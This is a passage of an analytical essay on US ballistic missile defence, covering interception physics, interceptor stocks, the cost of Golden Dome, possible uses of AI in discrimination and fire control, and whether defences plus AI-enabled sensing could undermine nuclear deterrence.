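| Terminal | Under a minute | A warhead falling through the air | THAAD, which the Army developed against shorter-range missiles | Each site protects a small area |

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system now protecting the American mainland from intercontinental missiles. An interception would go as follows:

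1. Satellites and forward radars detect the launch within about a minute and tell larger radars where to look.
2. The missile's motors burn out and it releases its warhead, along with any decoys. Radars track the whole group of objects, which engineers call the threat cloud.
3. Control centres on the ground try to pick out the warhead, assign interceptors to it and fire them towards a point ahead of it.
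4. The interceptor's booster accelerates the kill vehicle to about 7.2 kilometres a second and releases it. About a minute before impact, the kill vehicle's infrared sensor starts to see the objects as points of light. Its computer compares them with stored descriptions of a warhead, chooses one and steers into it.
5. Radars and satellite sensors look for signs that the kill vehicle hit the warhead.

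Decoys make steps 3 and 4 difficult. There is no air in space to slow a light object, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, or vary the objects' shapes, coatings and spin so that none matches the stored description. The kill vehicle can't make out shapes until a few seconds before impact, which leaves little time to correct a wrong choice.

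An attacker could also blind the radars. A one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up would create a region of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the main tracking radars would struggle to follow anything behind it.

Air resistance exposes light decoys in the terminal phase, but by then the warhead is less than a minute from its target. THAAD, a terminal-phase system, can reach targets up to 200 kilometres away, so covering the whole country would take many sites. Nobody has tested THAAD against an intercontinental warhead. The Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched midcourse interceptor, hit a target of intercontinental range in November 2020, under highly favourable conditions.

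Boost-phase interception avoids most of these problems. The burning motors are easy to see, the missile has not yet released its decoys, and one hit can stop several warheads. But the interceptor has to arrive within two to four minutes of launch. Even a successful hit may leave the warhead intact, so that it falls short of its target and perhaps explodes in Canada, Russia or China.

### How many shots it takes

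If each interceptor has a probability p of destroying its target, and the shots succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n shots works is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, two have an 80 per cent chance, three 91 per cent and four about 96 per cent. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, enough to fire four at each of 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 per cent.

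The 0.55 comes from 20 tests since 1999, in which the interceptors destroyed their targets 11 times. With so few tests, any value of p from about 0.32 to 0.77 is statistically consistent with the result. Four shots would stop a warhead 79 per cent of the time at the low end of that range and more than 99 per cent at the high end. The record also mixes three types of kill vehicle with different success rates, so the newest may do better than the average.

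But the tests were easier than a real attack would be. The physicists found that only two of the tests used targets of intercontinental range. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When the testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the kill vehicle with that difference in advance. The system has never faced several missiles at once, and it has fired a salvo only once, of two interceptors.

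The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon office that runs the system, rejected the conclusions of the study's first edition, according to Breaking Defense (2022). The Pentagon's testing office takes a position between the two, judging that the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. That judgement does not cover better decoys, so 0.55 is probably too high for an attack that uses them.

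The figure of 44 interceptors is firmer. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a guide by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, lists 40 in Alaska and four in California as of 2021. The physicists gave the same numbers in 2025. The total does not show how many were fit to fire on a given day.

### Why extra shots may not help

The formula assumes that shots fail for unrelated reasons. A decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool the next, because both have the same sensor and software. A design flaw would have the same effect.

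If there is a one in five chance that the enemy has a decoy that fools every kill vehicle, each shot must otherwise have a 69 per cent chance of working to keep the average success rate at 55 per cent. Four shots then have about a 79 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, compared with 96 per cent if the shots were independent. More shots could not raise this above 80 per cent.

Shared failures also make both the best and worst outcomes more likely. In this example, the chance of stopping all 11 warheads rises from 63 to about 72 per cent, because the defence works very well when the decoy fails. The chance that all 11 get through rises to 20 per cent, whereas with independent shots that would practically never happen.

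Even imperfect decoys can exhaust the stock of interceptors. A missile that releases one warhead and nine convincing balloons presents ten targets. Firing four interceptors at each target would use 40 of the 44 on a single missile.

### Readiness in late 2026

Missile defence readiness is how much of a defence system can work at a given moment. It depends on interceptors in stock, working sensors, trained crews and clear authority to fire. Defense Daily's *GAO Audit* reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined nine missile defence systems and found that the Pentagon had no comprehensive guidance for keeping them in working order.

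Two wars with Iran have drained the stock of shorter-range interceptors. In twelve days in June 2025, the United States used between 100 and 250 THAAD interceptors and 80 SM-3s. Israel and the United States tried to stop 322 Iranian missiles that month and stopped 273, or 85 per cent, according to the New York Times' *Israel Facing Prospect of War With a Depleted Missile Defense*. Those missiles were slower than intercontinental ones, so this success rate cannot be used for p in the earlier calculation.

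The second war began on 28 February 2026 and used far more interceptors. CSIS estimates that American forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 Patriots, which protect bases and troops, and 190 to 290 THAAD interceptors in the first 39 days. The estimate is cited in *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. By the end of July, the combined stock of Patriot and THAAD interceptors had fallen from almost 2,800 to about 1,100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026).

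Estimates of how much of the THAAD interceptor stock has been used conflict. The London institute's analysis puts the pre-war stock at about 360, which means that the 190 to 290 interceptors used in the first 39 days were 53 to 81 per cent of it. The Los Angeles Times reports that almost 40 per cent had gone by July. The starting figure may explain the difference. Military Times' *‘Race of attrition’: US military’s finite interceptor stockpile is being tested* (2026) gives a stock of 534 in December 2025, and the same use would be 36 to 54 per cent of that. The White House denies that there is any shortage, but has not challenged the CSIS numbers.

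Rebuilding will be slow. The table divides each pre-war stock by yearly production before the 2026 war.

| Interceptor | Stock before the war | Made per year | Years to make that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | about 2,330 | about 620 | almost 4 |
| THAAD | 360 to 534 | 96 | 4 to 6 |
| SM-3 | 414 | about 24 | 17 |

The Pentagon plans to raise THAAD production to 400 interceptors a year, which would help stocks recover sooner once factories can produce that many. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) describes the period until stocks recover as a window of vulnerability.

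The shortage of THAAD and SM-3 interceptors does not affect the 44 ground-based interceptors that defend against intercontinental missiles. It matters to homeland defence because plans to expand that defence rely on THAAD and SM-3 as extra layers. THAAD interceptors assigned to American cities would also be unavailable to protect bases in Japan.

Replacements for the ground-based interceptors are late. The Pentagon wanted the first Next Generation Interceptors, each with several kill vehicles, in place from 2028. In 2024, GAO called the schedule optimistic. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that motor problems have since caused an 18-month delay. If the whole programme slips by that much, the first interceptors will arrive in 2029 or 2030. According to Defense Daily's *MDA Director Says NGI On Track To Close Design Phase This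 Year*, the Missile Defense Agency's director still expected in April 2026 to finish the design phase by the end of the year. The plan is to deploy 21 interceptors, each with a lifetime cost of more than half a billion dollars.

Sensors are also a weak point. The midcourse system depends on a few large radars, and losing one could leave a gap in coverage. One of the two radars best at telling objects apart is on a floating platform that has to be in the right place before an attack. Its field of view is too narrow to watch several missiles at once. The other, in Alaska, was due to start operating in December 2024. It can watch several missiles at once but sees less detail.

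New satellites should eventually improve missile warning. Inkstick, an online magazine, reports that the contractor finished the first of a new generation of high-orbit warning satellites in January 2026, four months late. GAO (2026) found that the Pentagon was overestimating the readiness of critical parts of the low-orbit network, including the spacecraft.

Figures for interceptor stocks do not cover crews or the authority to fire. Officers have some minutes to decide whether to fire at a missile in its midcourse phase, but would have only seconds with the boost-phase defence that the United States now plans to build.

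### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China. In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, director of the programme, now called Golden Dome, said that it would give priority to the narrower goal of defending against attacks by "rogue" states and against decapitation, meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes two stages. The first, due by 2028, connects existing sensors and interceptors, and the second, due by 2035, adds new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

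The Pentagon aims for Golden Dome to have an initial capability by the summer of 2028, according to *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (Minadeo, 2026). The deputy director says the command-and-control system has done very well in several tests, but the programme has released few details about them.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. In *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for Congress, estimates that a system able to do what the president's order describes would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

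The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had to devise its own design for Golden Dome to estimate the cost. On the ground, it assumed three sites with 60 long-range interceptors each, four sites with the Navy's Aegis system and 35 regional defences, according to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*. It also assumed 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles in flight, usually while the missiles' motors were still burning.

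Those 7,800 interceptors could engage only ten missiles at once, because most of them would be out of reach at any given moment. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, which quotes CBO's report at length, they have to orbit low, at 300 to 500 kilometres, to reach a missile in time. Like the low-orbit warning satellites, they would pass over any one place quickly and need replacing after about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites at an average of $22 million each.

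The orbital layer would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at one time. Cheaper rockets would not lower the cost much, because CBO already assumes a low launch price and launches make up less than 5 per cent of it. CBO also says Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they have now.

General Guetlein replies that outside estimates misunderstand what the programme is building. CBO acknowledges that it costed a notional system and that the Pentagon's may be more limited. But the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings, so outsiders can't check his claim. Without the space-based interceptors, CBO's total would fall to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). That is still more than twice the programme's figure, though CBO's estimate covers twice as many years. In November, Senate appropriators asked for an independent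 estimate.

The Pentagon has not committed to building the orbital layer. Guetlein told lawmakers that if it proves unaffordable, "we will not go into production". For now, the Space Force is running a four-stage competition among 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion. ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein* (2026) lists the stages as designing the interceptor and testing its components, building a version that can go into space, proving that it works there, and proving that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. Flight tests should begin in 2027.

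Guetlein said in August that all 12 companies had passed the first gate. On 30 November, Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had dropped several from parts of the contest for not performing well enough at that gate, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems are out of the group writing software to control the satellites, and Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace are out of the group developing the means to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. SpaceX is still competing to build hardware. Both accounts may be true, since the companies had different tasks and could have passed some and done badly at others.

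### What AI can contribute

There is little public information about AI in missile defence systems. Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* says that defences "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence", but not what AI would do. The physicists mention machine learning only once, saying it might save time in estimating a missile's path and deciding whether to fire. They say nobody has yet quantified the gain.

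AI could help most with discrimination, which means telling warheads from decoys. A classifier could track each object for several minutes and classify it by how it spins, wobbles, cools and reflects radar. This could help because a balloon that matches a warhead at any one moment may still behave differently over time. The classifier would work better with both radar and infrared data, but current kill vehicles can receive little information from the ground after they separate from their boosters. The next generation should be less limited.

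In the earlier example of one warhead and nine balloons, a classifier that ruled out seven balloons would leave three objects. At four shots per object, the defender would need 12 interceptors instead of 40, so the 44 interceptors could handle three such missiles instead of one. But if the classifier also wrongly ruled out the warhead 5 per cent of the time, the chance of stopping the warhead would fall from 96 per cent to about 91 per cent. Firing more interceptors at the remaining objects would not help in those cases, because none would be aimed at the warhead.

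As with missile warning, developers would have to train the software on simulations, because as of 2021 no flight test of the midcourse system had included complex countermeasures. The Pentagon's testing office has found that current simulations do not match realistic threats in their decoys, debris and number of missiles. An enemy can also change its decoys after the software is finished, and a perfect copy of a warhead would defeat any classifier, as would a perfect copy of a missile truck.

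Tracking is easier for software because gravity determines a missile's path once its motors stop, and conventional algorithms predict that path well. Machine learning would be more useful while the motors are burning and the missile can still turn, or when a cloud of debris makes it hard to tell which radar return belongs to which object.

Fire control means deciding which interceptors to fire at which targets, and when. Ordinary optimisation software can do this for a few warheads. Checking the result of one shot before taking the next, a method called shoot-look-shoot, would save more interceptors. Suppose each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, and the defender fires two, checks whether they hit, and fires two more only if both missed. This stops the warhead 96 per cent of the time, the same as firing all four at once, but uses an average of only 2.4 interceptors.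 A stock of 44 interceptors could then cover about 18 warheads instead of 11.

Shoot-look-shoot, in which the defender fires a second interceptor only if the first appears to miss, depends on recognising a hit. Current satellite sensors for this task detect flashes but cannot track objects. They might distinguish a destroyed warhead from a burst balloon, but perhaps not from a piece of the rocket. AI could combine the flash with radar data to give a faster answer. If it misclassified one miss in ten as a hit, the chance of stopping the warhead would fall from 96 to 94 per cent, a small loss in return for the interceptors saved. No test of the midcourse system has used shoot-look-shoot.

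### What thirty seconds are worth in the boost phase

In the boost phase, the main thing AI has to offer is speed. How far a space-based interceptor can reach depends on its speed and on how long it has before the missile's motors stop:

reach = speed × (burn time − delay)

The delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's includes the time needed to detect the missile, judge whether it is a threat, choose an interceptor and send the order. If a missile burns for 180 seconds and an interceptor flying at 6 kilometres a second must reach it in that time, a 45-second delay leaves the interceptor 135 seconds to fly, enough to cover 810 kilometres. Shortening the delay to 15 seconds gives it 165 seconds and extends its reach to 990 kilometres.

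Each interceptor protects a circle with that radius. The ratio of the two areas, (810/990)², is about 0.67, so the faster system needs about a third fewer interceptors to cover the same launch sites.

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) applies a fuller version of this calculation to three threats. The table gives the results for interceptors that travel at 6 kilometres a second, with one interceptor in reach of each missile.

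| Threat | Time until too late | 45-second delay | 30-second delay | 15-second delay | Saving from 45 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fast-burning North Korean missiles (notional) | 100 seconds | 4,065 | 2,510 | 1,703 | 58% |
| 110 Chinese silo missiles | 190 seconds | 15,082 | 12,452 | 10,455 | 31% |
| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles | 345 seconds | 1,328 | 1,208 | 1,103 | 17% |

The estimate for the Russian case is misleadingly low because the model counts an interception as successful even 100 seconds after the motors stop, when the missile would already have released many of its warheads. In the model, interceptors also reach full speed instantly and never miss, so real constellations would have to be larger. Allowing two shots at each missile would double their size.

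Saving 30 seconds cuts the initial cost of a defence against the Chinese silos from $136 billion to $94 billion. This assumes that each interceptor costs $1.3 million, which Lair and colleagues call a best case. The 4,627 interceptors saved would cost about $100 billion at CBO's average of $22 million each.

Software could deliver only part of this saving. An earlier American Physical Society study, from 2003, estimated that cloud may hide a solid-fuelled missile for about 30 seconds, until it has climbed to seven kilometres. The defence then needs another 15 seconds to work out where the missile is heading. AI could shorten those 15 seconds, but it can't make a sensor see through cloud. Cutting the delay from 45 seconds to 30 extends the reach to 900 kilometres and reduces the number of interceptors needed by about 19 per cent. Cutting it to 15 seconds would also require better sensors.

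### The pressure to let machines fire

None of these delays leaves time for a person to think. The physicists' estimate of 45 seconds assumes that the system fires almost automatically, as soon as it has calculated where to aim. Lair and colleagues write that at 15 seconds there would be "functionally no decision time".

Adding a human decision would require more interceptors. In the 180-second example, giving an officer ten seconds to check the warning raises the delay from 45 to 55 seconds, which means the constellation must be about 17 per cent larger. If the missile burned for only 100 seconds, the same ten seconds would take 49 per cent more interceptors. An attacker can therefore increase the pressure to automate by building missiles that burn faster. Lair and colleagues cite an estimate that a solid-fuelled missile could burn out in 60 seconds if it carried up to a fifth less payload.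 After a 45-second delay, an interceptor could then reach only 90 kilometres.

The best-known cost estimate, from CBO, may already be based on automatic firing. CBO does not state how long a delay before firing it assumed, but Lair and colleagues infer from its results that it used about 15 seconds. If so, and if the missiles burn for 180 seconds, a 45-second delay would raise the number of interceptors needed from 7,800 to about 11,700. Congress could therefore approve a constellation that is large enough only if machines fire the interceptors, without having debated whether to allow that.

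Letting a machine fire a defensive weapon is less dangerous than letting it fire a nuclear one, because an interceptor launched by mistake carries no warhead. The American promise to keep a human in the loop applies to nuclear weapons, not interceptors. But a mistaken launch could still destroy a rocket carrying a satellite or a scientific instrument. The system would often have to fire over China to stop North Korean missiles, and kill vehicles that missed could come down in China or Russia. Either government might mistake this for an attack, particularly in a crisis.

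An enemy could also exploit automatic firing. Lair and colleagues suggest that China could use up the constellation's interceptors by regularly launching cheap research rockets with the heat signature of a real missile. A more cautious classifier would waste fewer interceptors, but it would need to watch each rocket for longer, and every additional second reduces the interceptors' reach.

One compromise would be to keep the system off in peacetime and let commanders set it to fire automatically in a crisis. They would have time to consider that decision, but they would be approving a rule for firing rather than each shot. The system could not stop a surprise attack while it was off, and a surprise attack on the country's leaders is now one of Golden Dome's two top-priority threats.

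Supporters of missile defence, such as the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research institute, argue that it can give senior decision-makers the time and options they need in a crisis. That is plausible for a president deciding whether to retaliate, if the president trusts the defence to stop a small attack. But the officers operating a boost-phase layer would have almost no time.

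## Whether better sensing and missile defence together could disarm a rival

The share of warheads that get past the defences, q, depends on how many warheads they face, because they have a limited stock of interceptors. The retaliation chain treats q as a fixed number. A defence that can stop eight warheads would stop only 2% of an attack by 400, but almost half of the attack if a first strike had already cut the rival's force to 18.

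### A small defence against a weakened retaliation

The table applies this to the state with 400 warheads from the earlier examples. It assumes that nine in ten of the surviving warheads receive the order to fire and that the enemy can stop eight warheads.

| What the state does | Warheads launched | Warheads that get through | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires first, with everything | 400 | 392 | 2% |
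| Retaliates after 30 per cent survive | 108 | 100 | 7% |
| Retaliates after 10 per cent survive | 36 | 28 | 22% |
| Retaliates after 5 per cent survive | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Retaliates after 2 per cent survive | 7 | 0 | 100% |

A small defence is much more useful to a state that strikes first than to one that has to face a full attack. The state that strikes first also chooses when to do so, which lets it check beforehand that its radars are working and its crews are ready.

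Missile defence also lets an attacker miss some targets and still escape retaliation. The attacker described earlier had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers. If each launcher carries one warhead and the attacker's defence can stop any eight, the chance that no warhead lands rises from 0.6 to 94 per cent. If the defence instead fires four interceptors at each of up to eight warheads, and each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of working, that chance would be about 77 per cent. Good decoys would lower it a lot, and so would any fault that affected many interceptors at once.

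Submarines are harder for a missile defence to deal with because each carries so many warheads. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, a defence that could stop everything one submarine fired would raise the chance that no warheads get through from 35 to 74 per cent. But a British submarine carries about 40 warheads, and a defence that stops eight would let 32 through, so a small defence mainly helps an attacker who is hunting mobile launchers.

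Even the weakened retaliation in the table might be enough to deter. The defence stops eight of the 18 warheads launched, and ten arrive. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that President Trump, discussing cuts to the American arsenal, told Fox News in November 2026 that "you only need about ten".

### The treaty that limited defences

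The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), the Johnson and Nixon administrations had concluded that they could not build a defence against a large Soviet attack. They preferred to negotiate limits, so that the Soviet Union would have less reason to strike first or to build more missiles to overwhelm American defences. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, and the two countries capped their long-range ballistic missiles in a separate agreement that year.

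The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) banned the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory. Each country could have up to 100 interceptors at each of two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A protocol in 1974 cut this to one site per country. The treaty also banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, presumably because a radar further inland could also guide interceptors.

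The two permitted sites make sense in terms of the retaliation chain. Interceptors around silos raise the owner's s, and interceptors around the capital raise its c by protecting the leaders who would order retaliation. Interceptors around every city would mainly lower the rival's q. The distinction was imperfect, since a capital is also a city, but 100 interceptors could not have protected a country from thousands of warheads.

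Events after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 only partly support the idea that unlimited defences cause arms races. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not feel threatened, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The two countries agreed to further cuts in 2002 and again in the New START treaty of 2010. But Russia also began work on new weapons to get past American defences. The American defence stayed small, with 44 interceptors, so these events provide little evidence of how Russia would respond to a large one.

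Russian negotiators got a line into New START's preamble about the "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive weapons. When the Senate approved the treaty, it declared that the treaty did not restrict American missile defences.

### What Russia and China object to in Golden Dome

For two decades, American officials said that their defences were meant for North Korea, Iran and accidental launches. President Trump's January 2025 order, *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025), dropped that limit and called for a defence against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". It also called for interceptors positioned to defeat a countervalue attack, meaning one aimed at cities rather than military forces. A state with only a few warheads left after a first strike would probably aim them at cities, so the same interceptors would also defend against its weakened retaliation.

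China and Russia made this argument in their May 2025 *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2025). They described a first strike with precise conventional weapons, perhaps combined with nuclear ones, followed by defences that would "repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". Their 2019 statement had complained about missile defence only briefly (Liang, 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*). They repeated the complaint in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*.

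China has more reason than Russia to fear being disarmed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates that Russia has about 1,700 deployed long-range warheads. If 5 per cent of these survived a first strike and the launch order reached nine in ten of those, about 77 would be launched, and stopping eight would remove a tenth of them. The same calculation for China's stockpile of 620 warheads gives 28 launched, and stopping eight would remove 29 per cent. But if only about 34 Chinese warheads are on launchers in peacetime, a surprise attack might leave one or two ready to fire, which existing American interceptors might stop. North Korea is even more exposed, with about 60 warheads and no working missile submarines.

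Russia objects to Golden Dome because its planners cannot assume that it will fail. In *What Will the U.S. Golden Dome Missile Defense Mean for Russia?*, Brown (2025) expects them to remain confident that decoys, jamming and sheer numbers would overcome it. But Brown argues that, with national survival at stake, they have to plan for a defence that works, at least against a Russian second strike.

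In CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*, Raymond Wang and Lachlan MacKenzie survey Russian and Chinese reactions to the programme. They found that analysts in both countries doubted that the United States could afford the system or that a later president would keep it. Chinese writers nevertheless took the programme as a sign of hostility, and Wang and MacKenzie think this signal may matter to China as much as any interceptor. They also call Russia's position on weapons in space hypocritical, given reports that it plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

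### Stopping the order

An attacker can also weaken retaliation by disabling the rival's command network, which lowers c. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this route and two others, destroying the weapons and intercepting them, in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit.

Delaying the order could be nearly as useful to an attacker as stopping it. Suppose a state plans to launch on warning and an attack on its communications delays the order by 15 minutes. The order still gets through, so c hardly changes, but by then most of the silo missiles have been destroyed. In the earlier example, the number of warheads that arrive would fall from about 259 to 97.

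Destroying a rival's whole command network would be very hard. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help an attacker track mobile and airborne command posts or target warning satellites. AI would not help much against command bunkers 700 metres underground, where the difficulty is reaching them rather than finding them. Nuclear states also keep several separate communication systems, some of which use little digital technology.

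AI-assisted cyber operations are the largest unknown. AI systems have become good at finding flaws in software, and nuclear networks almost certainly have some. Defenders can use the same tools to fix flaws first, and they can inspect their own systems, while an attacker must rely on incomplete intelligence. Winter-Levy adds that the attacker would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time and could not test the operation on the real target. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried about AI overall but also thinks an attacker is unlikely to gain outright control of a rival's warning system. Pimpale expects cyber operations to confuse officers, delay them or make them doubt their data.

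Even an attack that destroyed a country might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed Britain. The letter may order them to fire, and an attacker cannot know whether it does.

Attempts to get into these networks are dangerous even if no one intends a first strike, because an intrusion for spying looks much like preparation for an attack. A government that found one during a crisis would have good reason to think an attack was more likely, and might give more officers the authority to launch. Both reactions raise the risk of war by mistake.

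The same ambiguity affects "left of launch" plans, which aim to disable missiles before they take off, by cyber or electronic means or by bombing them. The name refers to a timeline, where events before the launch are to the left. In his order, Trump asks for the ability to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch". Using it against a single North Korean missile on its pad might be a limited act of defence, but using it against Russia or China would be hard to distinguish from the first strike they say they fear. Whoever ordered such an attack would also have to predict that the enemy was about to fire, with even less evidence than a warning crew has, because no missile would be in the air.

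### Could AI make disarming a rival affordable?

Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has prevented a disarming strike. The attacker has to prevent launch on warning, find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos and intercept any missiles that survive. It also has to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks very accurate, low-yield warheads might weaken that taboo by reducing deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

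The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. If only one side had such AI, it could build interceptors, satellites and underwater drones far more cheaply than its rival could build missiles.

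Pimpale draws partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent, and Pimpale thinks AI could do much of this work. But even if both became free, 31 to 51 per cent of costs would remain, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. That is possible, since production costs include engineers' time and expensive parts. Pimpale notes that a star tracker, a device for working out which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand.

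A tenfold cut would not reverse the ratio in Pimpale's example, because lowering the cost of stopping a missile from $10 million to $1 million would only break even. Pimpale's figure of $100,000 for a future interceptor requires a hundredfold cut.

The case is stronger if the attacker combines the defence with a first strike. Suppose the rival adds one missile, and the attacker aims two more warheads at it. The warheads cost $1 million each, and together they destroy the missile 95 per cent of the time. The defence then has to intercept the missile only in the few cases where it survives and its crew gets the order to launch. The table shows the attacker's average cost for each $1 million missile the rival adds.

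| Situation | Cost at present prices | Cost after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Defence alone, against a full attack | $10 million | $1 million |
| First strike and defence together | $2.45 million | about $250,000 |
| First strike and defence, but the rival launches on warning and saves 80 per cent of its missiles | $9.2 million | $920,000 |

If a first strike succeeded, a tenfold cut would be enough to reverse the ratio, and the rival could no longer solve the problem by building more of the same missiles. Launching on warning would restore most of what the rival had lost without building new missiles. A government that believed Pimpale's forecast would therefore be under strong pressure to adopt launch on warning, despite the risk of false alarms.

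These prices are illustrative, and real defences start out much more expensive. Even if its price fell a hundredfold, the orbital layer that the Congressional Budget Office assessed would cost $740 million for each missile it could engage at one time.

A rich attacker might accept a bad ratio if it could afford the total. In a longer blog post, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Scaled up from the budget office's design, they could engage roughly 130 missiles at once and would cost about $9.5 trillion over 20 years. A tenfold cut in cost would bring that to $950 billion, or about $48 billion a year, which the United States or China could afford. Such a system could be formidable against the remnants of a rival's arsenal, if the rival had not expanded or adapted in the meantime.

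The rival would probably have time to do both. Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to build these systems once its AI lead was large enough, and puts the present American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have similar AI long before the United States finished building. The forecast therefore depends on the lead growing, which Pimpale thinks could happen if the best AI systems speed up the development of their successors. AI may well take over engineering design before the mid-2030s, but factories, flight tests and rocket launches are likely to take longer to speed up.

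### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, mainly because an attacker would have to carry out every part of the attack at once and succeed on the first attempt. The attack would fail if the silos fired or even one submarine escaped. A plan with five necessary steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of success, would work 59 per cent of the time.

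That calculation understates the attacker's chances if missile defence can make up for an imperfect strike. Pimpale treats the defence as a backup of this kind, and the earlier example of the 100 launchers shows how much difference it could make. But an attacker would need to know in advance how well the defence would work, and the few American interceptor tests leave this very uncertain. With four interceptors for each warhead, the chance of stopping all eight warheads in a small retaliation could be anything from 15 to 98 per cent. None of those tests was against a real enemy's retaliation, and an attacker could not arrange such a test before striking.

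Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. To order a strike, the president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and risk American cities on that belief. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, and Winter-Levy thinks public opinion and moral limits would still restrain a leader with a technical advantage.

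Rivals also have cheap countermeasures that need no advanced AI, such as netting, decoys and driving their missile launchers faster. Winter-Levy suggests that they could also alter their missile tests to mislead software that learns from those tests. Pimpale replies that an attacker with better AI would adapt faster than the defender. That may be true of software, but new satellites and interceptors take years to build, while the defender can often respond with simple equipment such as trucks and sheet metal.

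The two sides agree that dangerous periods could arise when one state's technology improves faster than its rival can adapt. The United States tracked Soviet submarines unusually well for part of the Cold War because the Soviet navy was slow to respond. Winter-Levy points out that a rival would see an enormous interceptor network being built, but might never learn that the United States had used new software to interpret satellite images it already had. Better analysis of existing data is therefore the most likely source of a sudden advantage, and mobile launchers are the most vulnerable to it.

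The value of an imperfect strike is politically disputed. Many academics hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so great that destroying the rest would hardly matter. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20 and that reducing the number is worth the effort. Better AI makes this dispute more pressing because it raises the chance of partial success, while complete success remains a long way off.

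On the evidence so far, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument about Russia, whose arsenal is large and varied. Their argument is weaker for China while most of its warheads are off their launchers, and weakest for North Korea, where the attacker might need only modest improvements.

### The case that defence stabilises

In CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton take the opposite view, arguing that China and Russia want advantage rather than balance and were expanding their forces long before Golden Dome. In their view, a strong defence would give both governments one more reason not to attack and might draw them into talks. They also want the administration to be more open about the programme's cost and purpose.

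The administration says Golden Dome will strengthen American retaliation. In his order, Trump promises to "guarantee" the country's second-strike capability, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs the Building of the Iron Dome* (2025) says this will deter attacks. The mechanism is plausible because a surprise strike on the country's leaders might use only a few fast missiles, and stopping them would keep c high. This fits with how Golden Dome's director, General Guetlein, now prioritises such attacks.

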